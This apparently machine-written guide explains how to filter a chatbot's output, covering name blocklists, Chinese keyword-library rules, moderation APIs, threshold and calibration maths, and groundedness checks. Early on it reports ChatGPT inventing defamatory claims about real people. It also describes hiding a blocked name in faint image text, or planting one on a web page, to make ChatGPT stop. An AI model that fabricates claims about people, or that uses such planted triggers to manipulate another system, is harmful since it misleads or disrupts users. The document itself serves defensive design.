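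The filter seems to have checked the model's words as well as the user's. 404 Media reported that the error also occurred when someone asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The name is reversed in that prompt, but a correct answer would contain it in its normal form.

At least two of the people had objected publicly to false statements about them. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had been a whistleblower. Ars Technica reports that the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and that ChatGPT was failing on Hood's name by the middle of that year. Turley, an American law professor, had written that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal involving him and cited a nonexistent Washington Post article as evidence. He said that he had not sued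 and that OpenAI had never contacted him.

Ars Technica inferred that the other names were probably on the list because of similar complaints. OpenAI did not answer its questions, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* called the explanation speculation. The reporter replied that the filter was known to have originated in the Hood dispute. Complaints do not fully explain the list, however, since Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation and his name caused no error. OpenAI told the Guardian that one of its tools had blocked "David Mayer" by mistake, and it had unblocked the name by the time Ars Technica published its list.

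The name filter blocked true and false statements alike. It would stop ChatGPT from writing "Brian Hood went to prison", but also "Brian Hood was a whistleblower". A narrower rule might block the name only when "prison" appears in the same sentence, but it would still block "Brian Hood never went to prison", because it has no source to check the claim against.

The name filter also affected everyone else with the same name. Hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Outsiders could also trigger the filter on purpose. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, hid "David Mayer" in faint type in an image of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped, with no obvious way for the user to know why. Ars Technica suggested that a website could add a blocked name to its text to keep ChatGPT from processing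 the page.

The filter also left ways to reach the false statements. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, so the filter protected people only from what ChatGPT's users might read. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, note that filters on a person's full name both underblock and overblock. For instance, a reply could describe someone by job and home town without using the name. More sophisticated filters can catch other ways of referring to a person, but the information stays in the model.

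Alexander Hanff raised the same objection after discovering in 2023 that ChatGPT was describing him as dead. He asked OpenAI to erase his data, but he says the company filtered his name instead. He then demanded that OpenAI delete GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which it does not seem to have done. Binns and Edwards consider retraining a model without the disputed data effective but fairly costly. A name filter is far cheaper and can take effect at once, so it may make sense as an emergency measure while a company looks for a narrower remedy.

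### China's keyword libraries

In China, word lists are part of the official safety guidance for generative AI services offered to the public. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, calls for a comprehensive keyword library. The library should contain at least 10,000 keywords and be updated at least weekly, though the document uses "should" only for recommendations, not strict requirements.

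*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It repeats the figures in an appendix marked "for reference". Its main text says that providers shall use keywords, classifiers and other means to examine what users type. It also calls for technologies such as keyword libraries to check the output of models that run on a user's own device, with regular updates when the device is online. A word list suits this because it needs little computing power and no connection.

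The keyword library has to cover 17 of the standard's 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert state power or promoting violence or ethnic hatred. The other nine are kinds of discrimination. The guidance suggests at least 200 keywords for each of the eight and 100 for each of the nine. That adds up to 2,500, so a provider has considerable freedom in choosing the remaining 7,500.

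One of the eight risks is "dissemination of false and harmful information". Keywords can help find a known rumour, but a reply that corrects the rumour will probably contain the same words. The standard treats plain inaccuracy as a separate risk, which the keyword library does not have to cover.

Both documents combine the library with classifiers and banks of test questions:

| Component | Suggested minimum size | What it covers |
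|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | 17 risks |
| Classifiers | None given | All 31 risks |
| Questions that test generated content | 2,000 | All 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 17 risks |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Subjects such as Chinese history, culture, ethnicity, gender and health |

Together, the last two sets test for misses and over-blocking. An assessor draws at least 300 questions from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A model that refused every question mentioning ethnicity would do well on the first threshold but could fail the second.

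Repeated false matches can lead a provider to suspend a user. Under the 2024 document, providers should take measures such as suspending service when a user enters prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets providers set the number, but they must announce it. A provider that relied on keywords alone could suspend someone for quoting a slur in several complaints.

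Providers must also show that at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 or more test questions contain none of the 31 risks. Both documents define model-generated content as what the model produces before any other processing. A provider therefore cannot pass this test by putting a keyword filter on the output of an unsafe model.

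## Using a moderation API and setting its thresholds

The railway's word list missed the insult in "Perhaps an adult could read the timetable to you". A moderation API has a better chance of catching it, since its classifier was trained on labelled examples of whole texts. But those labels follow the vendor's policy, which may differ from the railway's.

### How a vendor trains the classifier

The vendor starts with a policy that human labellers can apply. For OpenAI's first service, Markov and colleagues defined five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and divided some of them by severity. The hate category ranges from calls for violence, through derogatory stereotypes, to neutral statements about a group. The policy allows content at the lowest level, which also includes quoting a hateful remark to comment on it. A reply that repeats a slur while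 filing a complaint would probably fall into this level.

Labellers still make mistakes. To find them, the team split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They then audited a sample of the texts where model and label disagreed. If more than 30% of the sample had the wrong label, people relabelled all the disputed texts.

Only 0.17% of OpenAI's random samples were hateful, so labellers would have to read about 59,000 texts to find 100 hateful ones. Active learning, which uses the current model to help select texts for labelling, raised the share to 3.09%, so they would need to read only about 3,200.

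Synthetic data, meaning examples written by a model or from templates, can fill the remaining gaps. The team started with almost no examples of self-harm, so they used GPT-3 to write some. They also used templates to correct a bias, because an early version of the classifier had rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. They took sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and inserted either a group of people, which made a hateful example, or an object such as "black blanket", which made a harmless one. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples reduced the bias somewhat and improved hate detection in general, but adding a much larger amount of uncurated synthetic text made the classifier worse.

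A classifier trained this way learns its vendor's policy. When Markov and colleagues compared their OpenAI classifier with Perspective API, theirs did better on OpenAI's test set, while Perspective did better on most categories of a test set from its maker, Jigsaw. The railway's policy matches neither vendor's, so the railway needs its own test set.

### What a call to the API returns

OpenAI's current moderation model, omni-moderation, came out in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), it is based on GPT-4o, accepts images as well as text, and did better than its predecessor in 98% of the 40 languages tested.

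A call returns four fields. For the reply "Only an idiot would miss that deadline", an abridged result might look like this, with invented scores:

```
flagged:          true
categories:       harassment: true,    hate: false,  violence: false
category_scores:  harassment: 0.81,    hate: 0.04,   violence: 0.01
category_applied_input_types:  harassment: [text]
```

The first field is true if the model classifies the text as potentially harmful in any way. The second gives a yes-or-no flag for each category, and the third gives a score for each. The last shows whether a score applies to text, an image or both.

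The railway's toxicity policy concerns only harassment, hate and threats, so its application should check only those categories, unless another policy needs others. If it blocked every reply for which "flagged" is true, it might block "Your train is late because a person was hit near the station", because the violence category covers any depiction of death or physical injury.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), a document from June 2026, reports how well the model does on text in each of its thirteen categories:

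| Category | What it covers | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| sexual | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services | 0.950 |
| violence | Death, violence or physical injury | 0.875 |
| sexual/minors | Sexual content that includes someone under 18 | 0.872 |
| self-harm | Promoting, encouraging or depicting self-harm | 0.841 |
| harassment | Harassing language towards any target | 0.832 |
| self-harm/intent | A speaker's own self-harm or plans for it | 0.826 |
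| violence/graphic | Death, violence or injury in graphic detail | 0.822 |
| hate | Hate based on traits such as race or religion | 0.790 |
| illicit | Advice on committing illicit acts | 0.747 |
| illicit/violent | Such advice involving violence or getting a weapon | 0.725 |
| hate/threatening | Hate that includes violence or serious harm | 0.711 |
| self-harm/instructions | Encouragement or instructions for self-harm | 0.673 |
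| harassment/threatening | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm | 0.637 |

AUPRC stands for the area under the precision-recall curve. Each threshold gives a precision and a recall, and plotting these pairs produces the curve. Suppose a classifier ranks five replies by score, and the first and third are toxic. A threshold that flags only the first reply has a precision of 100% and catches half of the toxic replies. To catch both, the threshold must flag three replies, and precision falls to 67%. Averaging the two precisions is a common way to estimate the area, and here it gives 0.83. A classifier that ranks every toxic reply above every acceptable one scores 1, while random scores give an area roughly equal to the share of toxic replies in the test set.

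The result therefore depends partly on how common each kind of content was in the test. Threatening harassment has the lowest figure, which is a concern for the railway because threats are probably the worst violations of its policy. But the figure may be low only because the test set had fewer examples of this category. A threat can also get a high score for ordinary harassment, so the railway should check both categories.

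OpenAI ran these tests on public data when it released the model, so the figures in a 2026 document date from September 2024. OpenAI notes that the tests do not cover newer datasets or models, and independent audits are a better guide to the model's errors. The document also gives no recall or false positive rate at any threshold, so the railway cannot use it to choose one.

### Severity levels

OpenAI's scores represent how likely a text is to belong to a category. Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, instead rates how serious the consequences of showing the text would be. It scores text from 0 to 7 in each of four categories: hate and fairness, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft's examples for hate include "I hate cats" at level 0, "I hate you" at level 2 and "All [identity group] are ugly" at level 4.

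A text can have a high probability rating and a low severity rating, or the reverse. "You are an idiot" could be rated this way because it is clearly an insult but a mild one, while a veiled death threat could have a low probability and a high severity.

A deployer chooses a threshold of low, medium or high for each category. Microsoft's documentation labels low as the least restrictive setting and high as the most restrictive, but it describes the opposite behaviour. Low flags everything of low severity or above, and high flags only the most severe content, so a deployer who trusted the labels and chose high for strict filtering would get the weakest filter.

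Even the medium setting may be too weak for the railway. Microsoft lists "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of low severity, although its definition of medium severity mentions insults. The low setting should catch such a reply. But low severity also includes slurs in direct quotations, so this setting might block the reply about the conductor too.

Azure deployers can also add their own blocklists and train custom categories, although Microsoft offers the latter only in English and as a preview.

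Adjusting a guard model's probability threshold is a poor way to adapt it to a different moderation policy. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 prompts and replies with five levels of severity. They tested guard models under a strict policy that allowed only benign text, a moderate policy, and a loose policy that banned only the two most severe levels. For each open model that returned a safe-or-unsafe verdict, they tuned a separate threshold for each policy. Even so, one of these models, Qwen3Guard, had a 19.2% lower F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on prompts under the loose policy than under the strict one.

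Part of that drop may come from the test's design. Half of the texts were unsafe under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one, and precision tends to fall when unsafe content is rarer. Still, training a model to separate safe from unsafe text does little to make it score a vicious insult higher than an obvious but mild one. Ding and colleagues trained their own model to score severity from 0 to 100, and suggest thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for the three policies.

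### Models that read the railway's own policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard checks text against a written policy, in which the railway can define insults, demeaning remarks and threats itself. OpenAI's guide shows how to request just a 0 or 1, or a fuller answer that names the violated rule and gives a short reason. The answer can also include the model's confidence as a word, such as "high", but the standard formats contain no numerical score. The railway would make the check stricter by rewriting the policy.

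Putting a new policy in the prompt may not be enough to make a model follow it. *SingGuard* (SingGuard Team, 2026) tested models on rules that changed at run time. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, was right about 65% of the time, compared with about 74% for a guard trained on examples whose correct label changed with the rules.

The performance of gpt-oss-safeguard depends heavily on the task. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the model received several policies at once and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger version answered correctly for 46.3% of texts. On two simpler tests, its F1 scores were 82.9% and 79.3%. OpenAI also warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy it received,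 so a plausible explanation does not prove that the verdict is right.

Reasoning also takes time. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, measured an average of 8 seconds per text for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard at its lowest reasoning effort and 63 seconds at its highest. Llama Guard 3, which uses a fixed set of categories and gives no reasons, took 0.83 seconds. The average F1 of gpt-oss-safeguard across six test sets fell from 90.5% at the lowest effort to 82.0% at the highest, still above Llama Guard 3's 74.6%.

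Newer guards are designed to be flexible without being slow. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, compressed their policy-reading guard's reasoning into ten internal steps, which made it about 11 times faster than a comparable model that writes its reasoning out. A guard may not need to reason at all to check replies. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that a small guard without reasoning did slightly better on replies than a larger one with reasoning and was about 150 times as fast, though the reasoning guard did better on users' requests.

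The three products give the railway control over different things:

| | OpenAI's moderation API | Azure AI Content Safety | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions of harm | Fixed | Fixed, with optional custom categories and blocklists | Written by the deployer |
| Result | Flag and score per category | Severity level per category | Verdict, with a rule and reason if requested |
| How to make it stricter | Lower the score threshold | Lower the severity threshold | Change the policy |

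### What a higher threshold gains and loses

Software that calls a moderation API often comes with a default threshold. Mozilla.ai's documentation describes a wrapper for OpenAI's API that rejects a text if OpenAI flags it or if its highest category score exceeds 0.5. Raising the threshold therefore can't make the check more lenient than OpenAI's own flags, and a deployer who wants that has to use the scores directly.

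The threshold need not be 0.5. In tests for *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, two guard models had their best F1 scores at a threshold of about 0.1. But F1 doesn't reflect how much each kind of error harms a particular deployer, so the best threshold for F1 may be wrong for the railway.

Take the earlier service that sends 1,000,000 replies a day, 5,000 of them toxic. Suppose its developers are considering two thresholds for the same classifier, with these invented results:

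| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Toxic replies caught | 4,500 | 3,500 |
| Toxic replies missed | 500 | 1,500 |
| Acceptable replies flagged | 9,950 | 995 |
| Precision | 31% | 78% |

The higher threshold has much better precision. It wrongly blocks 8,955 fewer acceptable replies a day, but it lets through 1,000 more toxic ones. The developers have to decide whether letting through one more toxic reply is worse than wrongly blocking about nine more acceptable ones.

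They can avoid part of this choice by using both thresholds. The application blocks replies above the higher threshold, sends those below the lower threshold to the customer, and passes the rest to a person:

| Score | Replies a day | Toxic | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the higher threshold | 4,495 | 3,500 | Block |
| Between the thresholds | 9,955 | 1,000 | Send to a reviewer |
| Below the lower threshold | 985,550 | 500 | Send to the customer |

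If the reviewers made no mistakes, the service would catch 4,500 toxic replies and wrongly block only 995 acceptable ones. At a minute per reply, the review would take about 166 hours a day, which is the work of roughly 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Nine in ten of the replies they read would be acceptable.

A slower model could replace the reviewers. At 8 seconds per reply, gpt-oss-safeguard would need about 22 hours to check the middle band one reply at a time, compared with about 94 days for all million replies. *SafeLens* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for video. A fast first stage settled the 67.4% of cases in which its confidence was at least 0.9, and a slower stage handled the rest. The first stage was right on 94.9% of the cases it settled, but its errors never reached the slower stage. Similarly, the 500 toxic replies below the moderation service's lower threshold would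 never reach the slower model.

### Setting the threshold from the costs of errors

If the developers can say how much worse a miss is than a wrong block, they can calculate the threshold. Let *p* be the chance that a reply is toxic. Sending it has an expected cost of *p* × C(miss), because it does harm only if it is toxic. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(wrong block), because blocking does harm only if the reply is acceptable. The application should block when sending would cost more:

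*p* × C(miss) > (1 − *p*) × C(wrong block)

Moving all the terms with *p* to the left gives

*p* × (C(miss) + C(wrong block)) > C(wrong block)

and dividing by the sum of the costs gives the rule:

**Block when *p* > C(wrong block) / (C(wrong block) + C(miss))**

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The application should then block any reply with a higher probability of being toxic than that, even if the reply is probably acceptable. Among replies at the threshold, it would block 20 acceptable ones for each toxic one.

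The same weights can be used to choose between the two thresholds in the example. If a wrong block counts as 1 and a miss as 20, the daily total is 500 × 20 + 9,950 = 19,950 for the lower threshold and 30,995 for the higher one, so the lower threshold is better. If a miss counted as only 5, the totals would be 12,450 and 8,495, and the higher threshold would be better.

The harm done by a miss can differ by category. The railway might decide that missing a threat is 100 times as bad as a wrong block, and missing a rude remark only three times as bad. Its thresholds would then be 1/101 (about 1%) for threats and 1/4 for rudeness. Greater severity lowers the threshold because it makes a miss worse, though it doesn't change the chance that the text is toxic.

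The method also shows when to call in a reviewer. Suppose the loss is 20 for a miss, 1 for a wrong block, and 0.5 for a review, including the customer's wait. If reviewers are always right, a review has a lower expected loss than sending the reply when 20*p* is greater than 0.5, that is, when *p* is above 2.5%. It has a lower expected loss than blocking when 1 − *p* is greater than 0.5, that is, when *p* is below 50%. The application should send replies to a reviewer when their chance of being toxic is between 2.5% and 50%, and block those above that range. The range would be narrower if reviewers made mistakes.

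These estimates of harm are judgements, and a company may easily underestimate how much a wrong block harms a customer. Writing the numbers down at least lets others challenge them.

### Why the rule needs calibrated scores

The cost rule uses the probability that a reply is toxic, but the API returns a score. The developers can use the score as that probability only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 5 in 100 replies with a score of 0.05 are toxic. If only 1 in 100 were, a threshold of 1/21 (about 0.048) would block 99 acceptable replies with that score for every toxic one.

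A classifier can rank texts well and still be badly calibrated. Squaring every score would turn 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.2 into 0.04 but leave the texts in the same order, so the AUPRC would not change. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard had a high AUPRC but unreliable confidence scores, with many wrong verdicts given at over 90% confidence. OpenAI's AUPRC results therefore don't show whether its scores are well calibrated.

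Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine open guard models on public datasets. To measure expected calibration error, they grouped verdicts by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct verdicts, and averaged the gaps. A group with 95% average confidence and 80% correct verdicts has a gap of 15 percentage points. The best models had average calibration errors of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on replies, and Liu and colleagues consider anything over 10% poor. Several models gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence.

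Liu and colleagues left out hosted APIs because a black-box model's scores cannot simply be read as probabilities. OpenAI said in 2024 that omni-moderation's scores now represent the probability of a violation more accurately, but its 2026 developer document does not give a figure for calibration error.

Even well-calibrated scores can mislead a deployer whose traffic differs from the vendor's data. Suppose a vendor calibrated its scores on a set of texts, half of them toxic. On those texts, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the text is toxic. In the service's traffic, there is one toxic reply for every 199 non-toxic ones. If the replies are otherwise similar to the vendor's texts, the odds that a reply with a score of 0.9 is toxic fall to 9 to 199, a chance of about 4.3%. That is below the cost rule's threshold of 1/21 (about 4.8%), so the service would send the reply to the customer.

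The deployer can correct an open guard model's scores before using them. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant, chosen on labelled examples so that confidence matches accuracy better. Liu and colleagues found temperature scaling more useful for classifying replies, while contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples, worked well for prompts.

Someone who uses a hosted API can leave the scores alone and measure what they mean. The developers could read 500 random replies from each range of scores and count the toxic ones, with results such as these invented ones:

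| Score for harassment | Toxic replies in 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 5 | 1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 15 | 3% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 | 12% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 300 | 60% |

If missing a toxic reply is 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold would be 0.6, the lowest score at which more than 4.8% of replies are toxic. This works as long as higher scores go with higher risk, even if a score of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of harm.

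In the range just below the threshold, finding 15 toxic replies in 500 is consistent with a true share of about 1.8% to 4.9%, so blocking might be worthwhile there too. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) warns that setting a threshold directly equal to the acceptable risk assumes perfect calibration and leaves no margin for such sampling error. The developers could read more replies from that range before deciding. They will also have to repeat the exercise when the classifier changes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its API and says that policies based on its scores may need recalibrating.

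## Checking answers for factual error

None of omni-moderation's categories covers falsehood, so the railway needs a separate check to catch a polite reply that gives the wrong refund deadline.

Suppose the railway's refund terms consist of two sentences:

> Customers who cancel before departure can claim a refund within 14 days of cancelling. The railway keeps a fee of €5.

The assistant drafts this reply:

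> If you cancelled before departure, you can claim a refund within 14 days of cancelling. The fee is €10, and the money will reach you within 5 days.

The deadline is right and the fee is wrong. The terms do not cover how long payment takes.

### Matching values to a source

The simplest fact check searches the grounding source for each number, date or name in the reply. It would flag the €10 fee, because the terms contain no 10. But it would accept "within 5 days", because 5 appears in the terms as the fee.

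A better check also tests whether the value has the right role. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for data that a model extracts from documents such as invoices. An exact match adds 0.30 to the score, and finding the value next to the right label, such as "Total Due", adds 0.40. A valid format and a plausible amount add 0.15 each. If the model correctly extracts a total of €1,234.56, the score is 1.00. If it swaps two digits and returns €1,243.56, it passes only the format and plausibility checks, and the score falls to 0.30. The program can also add up the items on the invoice and compare the sum with the total.

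These checks are fast and need no language model, but they have trouble with ordinary prose. A search for "14 days" would not find "two weeks", and the false statement "You can get a refund even if you cancel after departure" contains no value to look up.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Another approach is to split the reply into claims, short statements that a model can compare with the source one at a time:

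| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| A customer who cancelled before departure can claim within 14 days of cancelling. | Supported |
| The fee is €10. | Contradicted |
| The money will arrive within 5 days. | Neither supported nor contradicted |

The split has to keep each condition with its claim. Without "who cancelled before departure", the first claim would be false for some customers.

The last two results call for different responses. The application should never send the wrong fee. The payment time may be true, so the railway could either remove it from the answer or add the missing information to its terms.

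Some systems combine the results into one score. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, proposes a score for reports in which several AI agents investigate a technical fault. Claims fall into four groups: grounded (G), ungrounded (U), contradicted (X) and complementary (K), which means that a claim adds a compatible perspective. Each letter stands for the total weight of the claims in its group, and claims that rest on a tool's output weigh more than a model's inferences. The score is

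(G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily contradictions count. With Kamelhar's example settings, the system accepts a report that scores at least 0.80. It rewrites one that scores between 0.65 and 0.80 from the same evidence, and gathers new evidence for anything lower.

Such an average can hide a serious error. Suppose a reply contains four grounded claims and one contradicted claim, all with equal weight. Even with ρ at its maximum of 1, the score is 0.80 and the reply passes. For refunds, the railway would do better to block any reply with a contradicted claim, whatever the average.

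Splitting a text into claims does not always make a checker more accurate. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested checkers on whole summaries and claim by claim in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported text that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported text that it catches. Guessing gives 50%. A 355-million-parameter version of MiniCheck, a model trained for fact-checking, scored 68.8% claim by claim and 62.5% on whole summaries. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 71.2% claim by claim and slightly higher, 73.5%, on whole summaries. GPT-4o also did better on whole summaries, although its instructions differed between the two tests.

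### Model judges and the RAGTruth test

A language-model judge is given the source and checks whether it supports the reply, either as a whole or split into parts. Unlike a value search, the judge can match "two weeks" with "14 days".

In July 2026 Răduță and colleagues compared rule matching with model judges on RAGTruth, a public collection of replies by older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Human annotators had marked every passage that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it. The team counted a reply as faulty if it contained at least one such passage. They set the threshold for rule matching on 15,090 training replies and tested it on 2,700 others:

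| Type of reply | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text written from structured records | 0.776 | 0.667 |
| Summaries | 0.341 | 0.575 |
| Answers to questions | 0.338 | 0.569 |
| All 2,700 replies | 0.556 | 0.640 |

AUROC is the probability that a check rates a randomly chosen faulty reply as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Răduță and colleagues call rule matching a strong detector for structured data, but its F1 of 0.776 is about what a check would score by flagging every reply. The published figures imply that about 64% of the replies written from records were faulty, so flagging all the replies would give a precision of 64%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 0.78. The AUROC of 0.667 is a fairer measure, and it is only moderately better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

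The judges did much better, with AUROCs of 0.846 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.843 for GPT-5.4-mini across all 2,700 replies. Averaging each judge's score with the rule-based score lowered AUROC slightly, to 0.841 and 0.837, but raised average precision, a measure close to AUPRC, by about 0.01 in both cases. Răduță and colleagues conclude that a plain average gives the weaker check too much influence. They suggest learning the weights from data, or withholding a reply that is too poorly grounded according to either check.

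The team also simulated withholding the replies with the lowest rule-based scores. With no withholding, 65.1% of replies were free of marked errors. Withholding the lowest fifth raised this to 67.4%, and withholding the lowest half raised it to 76.0%. However, more than half of the replies withheld in the latter case (about 730 of 1,350) had no marked errors. In customer service, withholding half of all replies would probably annoy more people than it protected.

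Răduță and colleagues work for FlowX.AI and use the paper to promote the company's six-layer architecture. The test covered a simplified version of two of those layers, so it does not show how well the whole product works.

### How accurate current checkers are

LLM-AggreFact is a public benchmark of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, and each claim has a source document and a human label. Its leaderboard ranks checkers by average balanced accuracy across the datasets. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists MiniCheck-7B at 77.4%. By November 15, 2026, the best entry, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, had reached 79.45%, only about two points higher.

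In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.51% for a system that combines three models, a statistical tie with nimble-v4-max. They founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they finalized the system before testing it and released its verdict on every claim. The system accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its three models, used alone, accepted 89.1% and caught 66.6%.

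If these rates held for the railway and 50 of every 1,000 claims were unsupported, GauntletScore would catch about 39 of them and miss 11. It would also flag about 172 supported claims, so fewer than one in five flagged claims would be unsupported. The railway could not simply block every reply that such a checker flags.

A single wrong detail in a long text is especially hard to catch. One dataset pairs full news articles with multi-sentence summaries, 57 of which are unsupported. GauntletScore caught 33 of them, and its most accurate fast model caught 21. The combined system reads each summary sentence by sentence, which helped it find errors such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. It was also sometimes too strict, accepting only 71% of the supported claims from Wikipedia, partly because it rejected fair paraphrases.

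Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested models on 1,913 Japanese claims and found that scores fell when the relevant passage was in a longer source or the models received several sources. The railway should therefore give the checker only the section on refunds, not its entire conditions of carriage.

Human-labelled examples can improve a judge's accuracy. Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge, which gives a language model other summaries of the same article, along with the errors people found in them. They tested it on FaithBench, a set of summaries chosen because automatic checkers often gave conflicting results on them. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best method without such examples. The railway could similarly label past answers about its refund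 terms and show them to the judge, but it would have to review the labels whenever the terms changed.

FaithJudge's developers include staff of Vectara, an AI company that also makes the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). HHEM-2.1-Open has only 110 million parameters, so it takes little computing power to run. On FaithBench it scored 66.7% when it checked claims separately and 52.6%, barely better than guessing, when it checked whole summaries. The test was unusually hard for HHEM because the benchmark's makers had used HHEM to help choose the articles.

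Vectara also uses HHEM to estimate how often language models add unsupported material when they summarise a document. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2% in October 2026, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. These are estimates by an imperfect checker, but they give little reason to expect a newer model to make the fact check unnecessary.

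### Amazon's and Microsoft's groundedness checks

Amazon Bedrock gives each reply two scores. The grounding score measures how well the source supports the reply, and the relevance score measures whether the reply answers the question. AWS illustrates the difference with a source that names London as the capital of the UK and Tokyo as the capital of Japan. The user asks for the capital of Japan:

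| Reply | Grounding | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Japan is Tokyo. | High | High |
| The capital of Japan is London. | Low | High |
| The capital of the UK is London. | High | Low |
| It is raining outside. | Low | Low |

The deployer sets a threshold for each score. If both thresholds are 0.7, Bedrock blocks any reply that scores below 0.7 on either. Because a high score is good here, raising a threshold blocks more replies, unlike raising a toxicity threshold.

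The source can have up to 100,000 characters, the question 1,000 and the reply 5,000. The railway's 400-token replies would fit easily, at roughly 1,600 characters each. A long customer complaint could exceed the question limit, so the application may have to extract or shorten the question first.

By default, Bedrock uses its Classic tier, which lowers the score for any information that is not in the source, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. "I'm sorry your trip was cancelled" could therefore lower the score of an otherwise correct reply. Classic supports English, French and Spanish but not conversational uses. The Standard tier supports conversation and the same languages as Bedrock's Standard content filters. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) reports support for up to 60 languages in those filters. AWS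 suggests 0.7 as a starting threshold for conversation on the Standard tier. The two tiers can score the same reply differently, so the railway would have to retest its thresholds after switching. It also has to specify the tier in every update to the guardrail, or Bedrock resets the guardrail to Classic.

Azure AI Content Safety has a fast mode that returns only a verdict and a slower mode that explains which parts of a reply the source doesn't support. The service can also correct the reply, though this feature is still in preview. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, a summary calls a patient Kevin, and the service changes the name to Jane to match the source. The service supports only English but returns no error for text in other languages, so a deployer might not notice that they are using it on an unsupported language.

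In another of Microsoft's examples, a chatbot gives an interest rate of 5%, but the source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024". The corrected reply, "The interest rate is 4.5%", omits the date, so the customer cannot tell that the rate may have changed since.

### When the source is wrong or incomplete

A groundedness check cannot detect an error in its own source. Suppose the railway shortened its refund period from 30 days to 14, but the check still uses the old terms:

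| Reply | True? | Matches the old terms? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have 30 days to claim your refund." | No | Yes | Sent |
| "You have 14 days to claim your refund." | Yes | No | Blocked |

Automatic correction could change a true answer to a false one. Using a second model as a judge may not help either. Răduță and colleagues point out that the model that writes the answer and the judge that checks it can both accept a confident but wrong passage.

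Including both versions of the terms would not solve the problem, because Bedrock combines all the sources it receives before checking the reply, so a reply giving either deadline could pass. The railway should remove the old terms from the assistant's search index as soon as the new ones take effect, and record which version each answer relied on.

The source may also lack the answer, and a check can look for this before the main model writes anything. Abbes, Prato and colleagues (2025), in *Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness*, trained small models to decide whether a document contains enough information to answer a question. On a test set of Wikipedia questions, the best small model was right 90.2% of the time and GPT-4o 95.5%. On questions about news articles, the figures were about 89% and 98%. The small models need far less computing power, so the railway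 could use one to send customers with unanswerable questions to its staff. However, this check may accept a document that contains contradictory answers.

### Web search and repeated answers

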